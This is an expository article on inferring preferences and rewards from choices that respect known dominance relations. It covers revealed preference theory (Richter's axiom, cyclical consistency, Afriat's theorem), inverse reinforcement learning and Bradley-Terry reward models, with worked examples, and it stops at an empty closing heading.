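# Inferring Preferences That Respect Known Dominance: Monotone Rationalizability in Preference Learning

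## What choices reveal about a reward, and what they leave open

Preference learning means inferring what someone values from what they choose. Economists have done this since Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, mostly with records of what people buy, and call it revealed preference. Computer scientists took it up later and call it reward learning. They use it because it is often easier to demonstrate good driving, or to pick the better of two answers, than to write down in numbers what makes the driving or the answer good. In both fields, the analyst looks for a ranking of the options, or a numerical reward, that would explain the observed choices.

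Both fields also face the problem that many rankings explain the same choices, and one ranking, indifference among all options, explains any choices. To get around this, the analyst fixes some comparisons before looking at the data, for example that more money is better than less, and admits only rankings that agree with them. The choices are monotone rationalizable if at least one of these rankings explains them.

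### Menus and orderings

Choice data consist of the menus a chooser faced and the option or options they took from each. A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. The options can be baskets of groceries, gambles, ways of driving down a motorway or two replies from a chatbot. The framework in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) covers all of these. It does not restrict which menus appear, so the data may include a single menu or, as sometimes happens in a laboratory, every possible one.

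The analyst wants to infer a reward ordering from the record, which is a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Complete means that for any two options, either one ranks above the other or they tie. Transitive means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Any assignment of reward numbers to the options produces such an ordering, and if the list of options is finite, every such ordering can be produced this way.

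A single choice can leave many preference orderings possible. Suppose basket a holds 1 apple and 3 pears, b holds 3 apples and 1 pear, and c holds 2 apples and 1 pear. With ties allowed, there are 13 ways to order them. A shopper who can have a or b takes a. If this means only that a is at least as good as b, 8 of the 13 orderings remain, and c can still rank anywhere relative to a and b.

### The constant reward

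One of those eight orderings ties all three baskets. No later observation can rule it out, because when all options are equally good, any choice from any menu is a best one. A shopper could take a over b, then b over c, then c over a, and the three-way tie would still fit. Nishimura and colleagues point this out for choice data in general. In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey of the field, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note that a constant utility function (economists' usual term for a reward) rationalizes every set of purchase data, so the hypothesis that a consumer maximizes some utility is not testable on its own.

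Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell ran into this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the machine searches for behaviour that maximizes it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour of an agent that is presumably doing well. The agent moves between states by taking actions, and a policy specifies which action it takes in each state. One can think of the policies available in an environment as a menu and the observed policy as the agent's choice from it.

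Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's basic theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here R lists one reward per state, P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a holds those probabilities when the agent takes action a everywhere, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The inequalities mean that the agent can't gain in any state by switching to another action for one step and then returning to its policy. If R is zero in every state, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, whatever the policy and environment. A second environment adds more inequalities of the same form, which a zero reward also satisfies.

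Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change how the agent behaves. As Amin and Singh remark, whether the rewards of four states are (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) is a question of units. A more serious ambiguity arises because two quite different rewards can produce the same behavior in one environment. They show that a learner who can choose the environments can remove this ambiguity, in the best case with a small number of experiments. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, however, so they define an algorithm as successful if it recovers the true reward, up to units, whenever that reward is not constant.

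Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics that prefer, among all the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This gives an answer efficiently, since the search becomes a linear program, but the preference for sharp separation is a tie-breaking rule that isn't based on anything known about the agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the field's broader habit of adding constraints or assumptions until only one reward is left. A few comparisons known in advance are also an added assumption, but a more modest one that usually leaves several rewards possible. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who only wants a good policy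 can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

### Comparisons known in advance

A dominance relation is a ranking of some pairs of options that the analyst accepts before seeing any choice. The notation x ⊵ y means that x is at least as good as y. Nishimura and colleagues interpret it more strongly, as meaning that x is objectively better and everybody in the society would agree. The relation must be transitive and reflexive, but in practice it leaves many pairs unranked. Its strict part, written x ▷ y, holds when x ⊵ y but not y ⊵ x.

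The oldest example of dominance compares baskets of goods. One basket dominates another if it contains at least as much of every good, and strictly dominates it if it also contains more of at least one. So b, with 3 apples and 1 pear, strictly dominates c, with 2 apples and 1 pear. Neither a nor b dominates the other, because each contains more of some good.

For gambles over money, the natural relation is first-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one gamble above another if it gives a better chance of exceeding some amount and no worse a chance of exceeding any other. With prizes of $0, $10 and $20, a gamble that pays them with chances 20%, 30% and 50% dominates one with chances 30%, 30% and 40%, because it gives a higher chance of getting more than nothing (80% against 70%) and of getting more than $10 (50% against 40%). A certain $10 is not comparable with either gamble. It removes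 the risk of getting nothing but also the chance of getting $20, and reasonable people differ on how to trade one against the other.

The third instance comes from driving. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire described each state of a simulated car by three features: whether it is touching another car, whether it is off the road, and how fast it is going. They coded the features so that a higher value is always better, and assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights. A way of driving that scores higher on all three therefore earns more reward, whatever the weights are. This conclusion requires knowing that fewer collisions are better, other things equal, but not how many seconds saved are worth one collision.

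An ordering respects a dominance relation, or extends it, if it meets two requirements:

- whenever x ⊵ y, it ranks x at least as high as y;
- whenever x ▷ y, it ranks x strictly higher than y.

A constant reward satisfies every requirement of the form "at least as high", because ties are allowed, but it violates the strict requirement if there is even one pair with x ▷ y. In the driving case, Syed and Schapire get a similar effect by requiring the weights to sum to 1. At least one weight must then be positive, which rules out a reward that ignores every feature.

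In the three-basket example, the shopper's one choice left 8 possible orderings. Requiring b to rank at least as high as c reduces them to 4, including the one that ties all three baskets. Requiring b to rank strictly above c leaves only 2. One ranks a above b above c, and the other ties a and b above c. Both rank a above c. This conclusion requires both the choice and the dominance fact, because the shopper never chose between a and c, and dominance does not rank them (a has more pears, c more apples).

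The data can now also rule out every ordering that respects dominance, as happens if the shopper takes c from a menu that includes b. Choices from several menus can also conflict with one another even when no single choice looks odd. Nishimura and colleagues give the exact conditions under which no such conflicts exist.

### Among the best, or the only best

So far, a choice has meant that the chosen option is among the best on its menu. This weak reading allows ties with options that were not chosen. On the strict reading, the chosen options are better than everything else on the menu.

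Suppose a shopper takes one of two identical cartons of milk. The strict reading implies that the other carton is worse, which is absurd, while the weak reading does not. But if an experimenter asks people to mark every option they would be equally happy with, they do consider the unmarked options worse, and the weak reading loses that information. Nishimura and colleagues recommend the strict reading where there is good reason to think the unchosen options are worse, but concede that it can be too demanding for empirical work. Most records show only one choice per occasion, not whether other options tied with it.

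A constant reward would make every option on the menu best, so the strict reading rules it out whenever an option is left unchosen, even without dominance. In the basket example, reading the choice of a over b strictly leaves 5 of the 13 orderings, and adding b ▷ c leaves only one, a above b above c. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one choice, and it would be wrong if the shopper were indifferent between a and b. Choices are strictly monotone rationalizable if some ordering fits them on this reading and respects dominance.

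### Noisy comparisons

Both readings take the chooser to be free of error. People who compare two chatbot replies are not: they disagree with one another, and with themselves on another day. The usual model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a reward r and the chance that a judge prefers x to y depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}.$$

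Equal rewards give a chance of one half. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard use. Engineers modify a language model so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and reply. They then train it on pairs of replies in which a person preferred one to the other, minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). Developers train chatbots to score well on the resulting reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the formula approximates a complicated feedback process and does not imply that human values are literally a single number or follow a logistic curve.

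A constant reward no longer explains the choices perfectly here. It predicts an even split on every pair, so its loss is log 2, about 0.69, on each comparison, and any reward that captures a real tendency in the judgments will fit better. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, and people compare replies to the same prompt, so adding a separate constant for each prompt changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore still leave open whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

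Noise can also make a fitted reward rank two options wrongly. Suppose x's true reward exceeds y's by 1 and three judges compare them. About 18% of the time, at least two of the three will prefer y, and a reward fitted to those votes alone will rank y above x. An analyst who knew beforehand that x ▷ y could prevent this mistake. Respecting dominance here means requiring r(x) > r(y), or equivalently a predicted chance above one half that a judge prefers x. A judge can therefore occasionally prefer y without contradicting the dominance relation.

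All of this depends on the analyst assuming the right dominance relation, since the data do not supply it, and people sometimes want less of a thing that others want more of. On the weak reading, some ordering always fits the choices, even if it is only the one that ranks every option equally. So when no ordering that respects dominance fits, the choices conflict with the assumed relation. The chooser may have slipped, or the analyst may have been wrong about what is better. Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad to include it twice, once as it stands and once with its sign reversed. But if the designer does this for every feature, Syed and Schapire's algorithm loses its guarantee of ever improving on the expert it observes, and goes back to imitation.

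## Choices from a handful of menus: the two consistency conditions

To see how choices from separate menus can conflict, take a customer who rents servers and cares only about how many units of compute and of storage a machine has. Four machines rent for the same price:

| Machine | Compute | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 4 |
| d | 2 | 1 |

Assume that more compute and more storage are each better. Then c strictly dominates b because it has the same compute and more storage, and a strictly dominates d because it has the same storage and more compute. Dominance does not rank the other four pairs.

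There are 24 ways to rank four machines without ties, and only 6 of them put c above b and a above d. Suppose the customer now has to choose between a and b, and picks b. If this means that b is better than a, the choice alone leaves 12 of the 24 rankings, and adding dominance leaves only c, then b, then a, then d. With ties allowed, there are 75 orderings, of which 13 respect dominance, 44 rank b at least as high as a, and 2 do both. Those two are the ranking above and one that ties a and b between c and d.

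Next the customer has to pick between c and d, and takes d. This choice is reasonable too, since d has more compute than c, and the ranking a, d, c, b would explain it while respecting dominance. The two menus share no machine, so it is hard to see how the two choices could contradict each other. But write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y" and x ≻ y for "x is strictly better". An ordering that respects dominance and explains both choices would have to satisfy

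$$b \succeq a \succ d \succeq c \succ b,$$

which makes b better than itself. The two choices supply the weak comparisons and the two dominance facts supply the strict ones.

An analyst who assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of compute and storage would also have noticed the problem. Taking b over a gives up 2 units of compute for 2 of storage, so a unit of storage must be worth at least as much as a unit of compute. Taking d over c gives up 3 units of storage for 1 of compute, so a unit of compute must be worth at least three times as much as a unit of storage. The chain above also rules out every other reward that increases in both quantities, including rewards in which storage loses most of its value once there is enough of it.

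Of the four ways to choose one machine from each menu, only this one (b and then d) produces a conflict. A customer who chose by coin toss would avoid the conflict three times out of four, so two small menus are a weak test.

### Richter's congruence axiom

*Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) credits Richter (1966) with first working out which choices an ordering can explain when the options and menus are arbitrary. Richter used the strict reading, on which the chooser takes all of the best options on a menu and nothing else. His condition, the congruence axiom, says that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain of choices, and the chooser took y from a menu containing x, then the chooser also took x from that menu.

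Choices that an ordering explains strictly must satisfy this axiom. The chain makes x at least as good as y. Since the chooser took y, y is among the best options on its menu, so x must be too, and on the strict reading the chooser takes all the best options. Richter proved the converse, that some ordering strictly explains any choices that satisfy the axiom. Dziewulski and colleagues restate the axiom as a ban on cycles, under which no chain of choices may lead from x to y if the chooser once took y but not x from a menu containing both.

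The server customer's choices satisfy Richter's axiom. The customer chose b over a and d over c, and these two choices do not form a chain because they have no machine in common. The comparisons that link them, a over d and c over b, come from dominance, which the axiom does not use.

*A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2014) describes two lines of research that had little contact for decades. Theorists followed Richter, who worked with abstract options and assumed that the data include all of a person's best options. Empirical work followed Afriat, whose 1967 theorem is about shoppers who prefer more to less and requires only one observed purchase per budget. Nishimura, Ok and Quah wanted conditions that apply to arbitrary menus, like Richter's, and also use what the analyst knows about dominance, like Afriat's.

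### Cyclical consistency

Their condition for the weak reading uses an inference from dominance. If the customer takes b from {a, b}, then b is at least as good as a. Since a is strictly better than d, b must also be strictly better than d, even though d was not on the menu. The chosen option is therefore strictly better than every option that something on the menu strictly dominates.

For a menu M, let M↓ be the set of options x such that y ⊵ x for some y in M. M↓ includes every option in M, because every option weakly dominates itself. Let M↓↓ be the set of options x such that y ▷ x for some y in M. A chooser who takes an option from M treats it as at least as good as everything in M↓ and strictly better than everything in M↓↓.

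Now take any menus M₁, …, M_k, with k at least 2 and repetitions allowed, and let x₁, …, x_k be options that the chooser took from them. Cyclical consistency requires that whenever

$$x_1 \in M_2^{\downarrow},\quad x_2 \in M_3^{\downarrow},\quad \dots,\quad x_{k-1} \in M_k^{\downarrow},\quad x_k \in M_1^{\downarrow},$$

it is also true that

$$x_1 \notin M_2^{\downarrow\downarrow},\quad x_2 \notin M_3^{\downarrow\downarrow},\quad \dots,\quad x_{k-1} \notin M_k^{\downarrow\downarrow},\quad x_k \notin M_1^{\downarrow\downarrow}.$$

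The first line implies that x₂ is at least as good as x₁, x₃ is at least as good as x₂, and so on back to x₁. All k options must then be equally good, and the second line excludes any strict comparison that would contradict this. If M₁ and M₂ are the same menu and x₁ and x₂ are the same option, the condition reduces to requiring that the chooser never take an option when something on the same menu strictly dominates it.

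For the servers, M₁ is {a, b} with choice b, and M₂ is {c, d} with choice d. Since c ▷ b, b belongs to M₂↓↓, and since a ▷ d, d belongs to M₁↓↓. The choices form a cycle with two strict comparisons, which violates the condition.

There is a shorter way to put it, which Nishimura and colleagues owe to an anonymous referee. Draw an arrow from x to y whenever the chooser took x from a menu containing y, and whenever x ⊵ y. Write x ≽* y if some path of arrows leads from x to y. In mathematical terms, ≽* is the transitive closure of the direct revealed preference relation joined with the dominance relation. Choices are cyclically consistent exactly when

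$$x \succeq^{*} y \ \text{ implies that } \ y \triangleright x \ \text{ is false.}$$

In the example, the arrows lead from b to a, from a to d and from d to c. So b ≽* c, although c strictly dominates b.

### Why an ordering exists whenever the condition holds

The central theorem, which Nishimura and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017, is that choices are monotone rationalizable if and only if they are cyclically consistent. It holds for any options, any collection of menus and any dominance relation.

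One direction has a short proof. If an ordering explains the choices and respects dominance, then x is at least as good as y whenever there is an arrow from x to y, and therefore whenever there is a path from x to y. Such a path rules out y ▷ x, which would require y to be strictly better than x.

For the other direction one has to produce an ordering from choices that pass the test:

1. Join the choices and the dominance facts, and form ≽*. This is a transitive ranking, but it usually leaves some pairs unranked.
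2. Complete it. By a theorem of Szpilrajn, any such ranking extends to a complete one in which all the strict comparisons stay strict. Call the result ≽.
3. Check that ≽ explains the choices. If the chooser took x from a menu containing y, there is an arrow from x to y, so x ≽* y and therefore x ≽ y.
4. Check that strict dominance has survived. If x ▷ y, there is an arrow from x to y. Cyclical consistency rules out a path back, so x is already strictly above y in ≽*, and the completion keeps it there.

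The proof uses cyclical consistency only in the last check. The server customer's two choices violate this condition. Their arrows form a cycle, so ≽* ties all four machines. Steps 1 to 3 still work, but they produce total indifference, which explains both choices but violates both dominance facts.

With a finite list of options, we can complete the ranking by placing at the top an option that no other option strictly beats, along with any options tied with it, and then repeating with the rest. For infinite collections, Szpilrajn's theorem requires some form of the axiom of choice, and the proof shows that an ordering exists without giving a way to construct it.

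### Monotone congruence

The strict reading needs a stronger condition, which the 2014 paper named the monotone congruence axiom. It has two requirements:

- if x ≽* y, and the chooser took y from a menu that contains x, then the chooser took x from that menu as well;
- if x ≽* y, then y ▷ x is false.

The first condition is Richter's axiom with dominance arrows allowed in the chain, and the second is cyclical consistency. Nishimura and colleagues prove that choices satisfy both conditions if and only if they are strictly monotone rationalizable. If the analyst knows nothing about dominance, so that each option dominates only itself, the result reduces to Richter's theorem.

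A machine e with 1 unit of compute and 1 of storage, which is worse than both a and b, shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose a customer takes a from {a, b}, and later takes only b from {a, b, e}. On the weak reading these choices are consistent, because if a and b are tied, with e below them, both choices are among the best available. Arrows run from a to b and from b to a, but neither machine dominates the other, so the choices are cyclically consistent. They fail monotone congruence, because a ≽* b but the customer took b and not a from {a, b, e}. On the strict reading the choices contradict each other, since the earlier one makes a better than b and the later one makes b better than a.

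Nishimura and colleagues showed in 2014 that choices are cyclically consistent exactly when one can add options from the same menus to the recorded choices so that the enlarged record satisfies monotone congruence. Here it is enough to record both a and b as acceptable choices from both menus.

In the server example, no two different machines dominate each other. Whenever this holds, monotone congruence is equivalent to Richter's axiom and cyclical consistency together. Any cycle that violates monotone congruence either contains a strict dominance arrow, and so violates cyclical consistency, or consists only of choices, and so violates Richter's axiom. Neither of the simpler conditions implies the other. The customer who took b and then d satisfied Richter's axiom but failed cyclical consistency, while the one who took a and then b satisfied cyclical consistency but failed Richter's axiom.

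Monotone congruence requires more than this when different options are equivalent. Consider two bets on a fair coin. One pays $2 on heads and $1 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $2 on tails. Both give an even chance of $1 or $2, so each weakly dominates the other under stochastic dominance. Someone who takes only the heads bet from a menu of the two satisfies both Richter's axiom and cyclical consistency. But an ordering that respects dominance must rank the bets equally, so it cannot make the heads bet the only best option, and this harmless choice fails monotone congruence.

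The proof of the strict theorem uses the same completed ordering ≽ as before. If the chooser took y from a menu that also contains x, there is an arrow from y to x. If no path leads back from x to any option chosen from that menu, then y is strictly above x in ≽*, and Szpilrajn's theorem keeps it strictly above in ≽. So an option can be best on an observed menu only if it has a path to an option chosen from that menu. Monotone congruence ensures that the chooser took every such option, so the best options are exactly the chosen ones.

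### From an ordering to a continuous reward

When quantities can be any number, some orderings do not correspond to any numerical reward. For example, ranking machines by compute first and using storage only to break ties respects dominance, but no assignment of real numbers to all possible machines reproduces that ranking. Analysts also often want to predict choices from new menus, and an ordering may have no best option on a menu with infinitely many. A continuous reward always has a best option if the menu is compact, which for menus of number pairs means that the menu is bounded and includes its boundary.

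Nishimura and colleagues show that a continuous reward exists under the following assumptions:

- the options form a locally compact and separable metric space, such as all pairs of non-negative numbers;
- dominance survives limits, meaning that if each xₙ ⊵ yₙ and the two sequences converge to x and y, then x ⊵ y;
- there are finitely many menus, each of them compact;
- the options taken from each menu form a closed set, as they do whenever there are finitely many.

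Cyclical consistency then holds exactly when some continuous reward respects dominance and gives every chosen option the highest value on its menu. Under the same assumptions, monotone congruence holds exactly when some continuous reward gives the highest value on each menu only to the chosen options. Requiring the reward to be continuous changes neither condition, so the requirement has no testable consequences on these data.

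The proof replaces Szpilrajn's theorem with a 1983 theorem by Levin, which completes a ranking continuously provided that the ranking is preserved under limits. The main step is to show that ≽* meets this condition. Suppose a path uses the same menu twice. It passes through an option x that the chooser took from that menu, and later goes from an option taken from the same menu to some y on it. Since the chooser took x from a menu that also contained y, an arrow leads directly from x to y, and the steps in between are unnecessary. No path therefore needs more choice arrows than there are menus. This bounds the length of paths, so limits of paths are again paths.

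With infinitely many menus, this argument fails, and sometimes the conclusion does too. Dziewulski and colleagues retell an example from Reny (2015) in which a shopper makes an endless series of purchases, each revealed strictly better than the one before. The baskets approach a limit that the shopper could have afforded when making the first purchase. A continuous reward would have to be higher at the limit than at the first basket, since it rises with each purchase. But it can't be higher there, because the shopper chose the first basket when the limit was affordable. These choices are cyclically consistent, so an ordering explains them, but no continuous reward does.

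### Running the test

For a finite data set, Nishimura and colleagues give a procedure with four steps:

1. Check that the chooser never took an option when something on the same menu strictly dominated it.
2. List all the options the chooser ever took. Draw a link from x to y, both on the list, if the chooser took x from a menu that contains y or something that dominates y.
3. Find the cycles among these links.
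4. Check every cycle for a strict link, meaning one where the menu from which the chooser took x contains something that strictly dominates y. If any cycle has one, the choices are not monotone rationalizable.

Each link combines a choice with a dominance fact, so the list needs only the options that were chosen. For the two server choices, these are b and d. Neither is dominated on its own menu, so both pass step 1. Option b links to d because a was on the menu with b and a ▷ d, and d links to b because c was on the menu with d and c ▷ b. Both links are strict and they form a cycle, so the customer fails the test.

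If the list has m options, step 2 takes at most m(m − 1) checks, which is 2,450 for 50 options. The time per check depends on the menus and the dominance relation. If the menus are short and each machine is described by two numbers, each check compares a few pairs of numbers. For step 3, Nishimura and colleagues suggest Warshall's algorithm, a standard method for finding which options lead to which. It goes through the list one option z at a time, and whenever x leads to z and z leads to y, it records that x leads to y. The number of elementary operations grows with the cube of m. For 50 options it is about 125,000, which a computer does in well under a second.

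A large data set can contain an enormous number of cycles, but there is no need to list them. For each strict link from x to y, it is enough to check whether y leads back to x.

The test for monotone congruence differs only in step 4. For each link from x to y in a cycle, the analyst also checks that the chooser took every option on x's menu that weakly dominates y, including y itself if it was there. In this test, a link from a chosen option to itself counts as a cycle. The customer who took a from {a, b} and only b from {a, b, e} fails, because the links between a and b form a cycle and the customer did not take a from the larger menu.

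A failed test does not show which comparison is wrong. In the chain b ≽ a ≻ d ≽ c ≻ b, dropping any one of the four comparisons leaves the other three consistent. The customer may have chosen by mistake on either menu, or may have no use for a fourth unit of storage. Because a single mistake can produce a failure, a statistical version of the test is needed to tell whether the failure is systematic.

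### What every admissible ordering agrees on

When choices pass, more than one ordering usually fits them. An ordering is admissible if it respects dominance and explains the choices on the weak reading. An analyst can avoid picking one arbitrarily by asking which comparisons hold in all admissible orderings. Economists call this the recoverability problem, after Varian (1982).

Every admissible ordering ranks x at least as high as y if and only if x ≽* y, where ≽* is the relation from the proof. Every admissible ordering ranks x strictly higher than y if and only if some path from x to y includes a strict dominance arrow. Nishimura and colleagues prove both statements for purchases from budgets, and the same argument applies to other menus.

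A path from x to y forces x to be ranked at least as high as y, because each arrow along it forces such a comparison. No other comparisons are forced. If no path leads from x to y, we can add an imaginary observation in which the chooser takes y from the menu {x, y}. This adds an arrow from y to x, which could close a cycle only if there were a path from x to y. The enlarged record is therefore still cyclically consistent, and the ordering from the proof ranks y strictly above x. If there are paths from x to y but none contains a strict dominance arrow, the cycles created by the imaginary choice contain no strict comparison, so the record stays consistent and some admissible ordering ties x and y.

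Go back to the customer who has made only one choice, b over a. Dominance alone settles two of the six pairs of machines, and the choice alone settles one. Together they settle all six:

| Comparison | Where it comes from | Strict in every admissible ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| c over b | dominance | yes |
| a over d | dominance | yes |
| b over a | the choice | no |
| c over a | c ▷ b, then the choice | yes |
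| b over d | the choice, then a ▷ d | yes |
| c over d | c ▷ b, the choice, then a ▷ d | yes |

The analyst can therefore predict that the customer would take c from {a, c}, a menu the customer has never seen.

Such predictions are limited, as adding a machine f with 2 units of each shows. It dominates d, but no path connects it with a, b or c, so it could be the best of the five machines or the second worst. A stronger assumption would narrow this down. If the reward is a weighted sum, the choice of b over a implies that f's reward lies between theirs, possibly equal to one or both. Varian assumed instead that the reward is concave, which roughly means that mixtures are no worse than extremes. Since f is halfway between a and b, concavity makes it at least as good as a, but still allows it to be better than b.

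Nishimura and colleagues do not assume concavity because it can be false, though they recover fewer comparisons without it. When the options are amounts of money paid in different states of the world, concavity excludes people who like risk, and an analyst who imposes it on such a person may draw wrong conclusions. The comparisons in ≽* depend only on the record, on dominance and on the customer having some ordering.

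### Without transitivity

That last assumption includes transitivity, which people sometimes violate by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) reports that shoppers and experimental subjects routinely violate GARP, the version of cyclical consistency for purchases. They less routinely violate a weaker condition that rules out only strict cycles between two observations.

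In one example, a shopper makes three purchases, spending 22 each time. Each time, the next basket in the circle would have cost 13, so the first basket is strictly better than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first. This cycle violates GARP. But no two of the purchases conflict by themselves, because when the shopper bought the second basket, the first would have cost 25, which is more than the shopper spent, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

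Aguiar and colleagues prove that purchases satisfy the weaker condition exactly when a less demanding kind of preference explains them. This kind of preference assigns a number to each pair of baskets instead of to each basket. It can be circular, but it must keep a limited form of transitivity. If x strictly dominates z, and z is at least as good as y, then x must be strictly better than y.

Even this small piece rules out the two server choices. Since c ▷ b and b is at least as good as a, c must be strictly better than a. But since a ▷ d and d is at least as good as c, a must be strictly better than c, a contradiction. Anyone who wants to explain choosing b over a and d over c while keeping both dominance facts must also give up this rule, and say that a machine can be clearly better than b without being better than the machine b was chosen over.

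For the strict reading, Freer and Martinelli (2021), in *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference*, study which conditions remain when they drop transitivity entirely. With no further assumptions about preferences, it is enough to check two menus at a time. If the chooser took x from one menu and y from another that also contained x, then y must not be among the options left behind on the first menu. Requiring the preference to rank every pair adds nothing to this condition, because without transitivity one can fill in the missing comparisons freely.

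However, such preferences may not support predictions. If the shopper were offered only the three baskets, none would be best, because each is worse than one of the others. A reward that gives each basket a single number can't reproduce this circle either.

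## A shopper on a budget: more goods are better

Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper spends $9 on 4 apples and 1 pear. The menu was every basket that costs $9 or less, including 1 apple and 4 pears for $6. We therefore infer that the shopper finds (4, 1) at least as good as (1, 4).

"More is better" makes this comparison strict. A shopper who had picked (1, 4) would have had $3 left, enough for one more of each fruit. So (2, 5) was also on the menu, and it strictly dominates (1, 4). Since (4, 1) is at least as good as (2, 5), (4, 1) is strictly better than (1, 4). The same argument works for every basket that costs less than $9, because the shopper could have used the change to buy a little more of something. It doesn't work for a basket that costs exactly $9, because anything that dominates that basket costs more. In the notation for general menus, M↓↓ is the set of baskets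 that cost less than $9. The menu is infinite, but the analyst only has to check what each basket would have cost.

On another day apples cost $1 and pears $2, and the same shopper spends $9 on 1 apple and 4 pears. The bundle (4, 1) would have cost $6, so (1, 4) must now be strictly better than (4, 1). The shopper buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive, and no reward that increases in both fruits explains both purchases.

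The argument requires goods that come in small enough amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who buys one unit of good 1 when the prices are $3 and $2, and one unit of good 2 when they are $2 and $3. Each time, the other good was $1 cheaper. But if goods come only in whole units, the shopper couldn't have bought anything more with that dollar, so both choices are reasonable for someone indifferent between the two goods. The strict comparison holds again if the shopper can spend the dollar on something else that comes in any amount, even if the analyst never observes it.

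### GARP and Afriat's theorem

At purchase t, the shopper faces prices p_t and buys basket x_t. Basket x_s would have cost p_t · x_s at those prices. Basket x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t, and strictly so if the inequality is strict. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from x_t to x_s, then x_s is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x_t. This is cyclical consistency applied to budgets. With only two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough.

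In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that, for finitely many purchases at positive prices, the following statements are equivalent:

1. Some ordering explains the purchases and is locally non-satiated, meaning that arbitrarily close to every basket there is a better one.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

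4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing reward explains the purchases.

The first statement is much weaker than "more is better" because it does not specify which nearby basket is better. But whenever the first statement holds, the fourth does too. Purchases from budgets therefore cannot distinguish a shopper who always wants more of everything from one who is merely never fully satisfied.

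In the third statement, u_t is the reward from basket x_t, and λ_t is the reward value of an extra dollar at purchase t. The inequality means that the reward from x_s is at most the reward from x_t plus the value of the extra money x_s would have cost at purchase t. At each of the shopper's two purchases above, the other basket would have cost $3 less than the one bought, so the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

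If the inequalities have a solution, it gives a reward directly:

$$U(x) = \min_t \{\, u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \,\}.$$

Each purchase contributes one linear formula, and a basket's reward is the lowest value that any of these formulas gives it. This explains the data because no basket that was affordable at purchase t has a higher reward than x_t. Any such basket cost no more than x_t did, so formula t gives it at most u_t, and its reward can't be higher than that. The reward of x_t is exactly u_t, because the inequalities ensure that no other formula gives it less.

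Suppose the shopper had instead bought (1, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 1) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase costs $6, and the other basket would have cost $9 at the same prices. Setting both u's to 0 and both λs to 1 solves the inequalities. The resulting reward for a apples and b pears is the smaller of 2a + b − 6 and a + 2b − 6. Both purchased baskets have reward 0, and no basket the shopper could have afforded has a higher reward.

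The hard part of the theorem is to show that GARP guarantees a solution. Dziewulski and colleagues do this by sorting the purchases into levels, with those that nothing else beats at the top. Top-level purchases get u = 0 and λ = 1. Each lower level then gets a u small enough to satisfy the caps set by the purchases above it, and λs large enough to keep its own caps from falling below the u's already assigned. Such λs exist because, when the shopper bought a lower-level basket, every higher-level basket cost more, and multiplying that positive difference by a large enough λ raises the cap as far as necessary. The proof uses GARP only within levels, where it ensures that when the shopper bought one basket, no other basket from the same level was cheaper.

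### Why concavity costs nothing here

Afriat's theorem provides a concave reward without any assumption of concavity, because the reward is the minimum of several linear functions, and such a minimum is always concave. The linear functions come from the prices. A straight line bounds each budget, and a linear function that is constant along that line can cap the reward of everything on the menu.

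General menus have no budget line. Suppose someone chooses 4 apples over a bag of 3 apples and 3 pears, and on another day chooses 4 pears over the same bag. Each menu has only two options, and dominance ranks neither pair, so the choices are cyclically consistent. The sum of the cubes of the two quantities explains them, giving 64 to each chosen option and 54 to the bag. A concave reward cannot explain them without violating dominance, because it would make 2 apples and 2 pears, the midpoint of the two chosen options, at least as good as the worse of them, and therefore at least as good as the bag, which contains more of both fruits.

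On a budget, the same person would spend everything on the cheaper fruit. A reward that simply counts pieces of fruit also explains that choice, and it is concave. So a dislike of mixtures can show up in choices from two-option menus, but not in choices from linear budgets. Nishimura and colleagues add that concavity has no meaning for options that can't be averaged.

### Measuring the size of a failure

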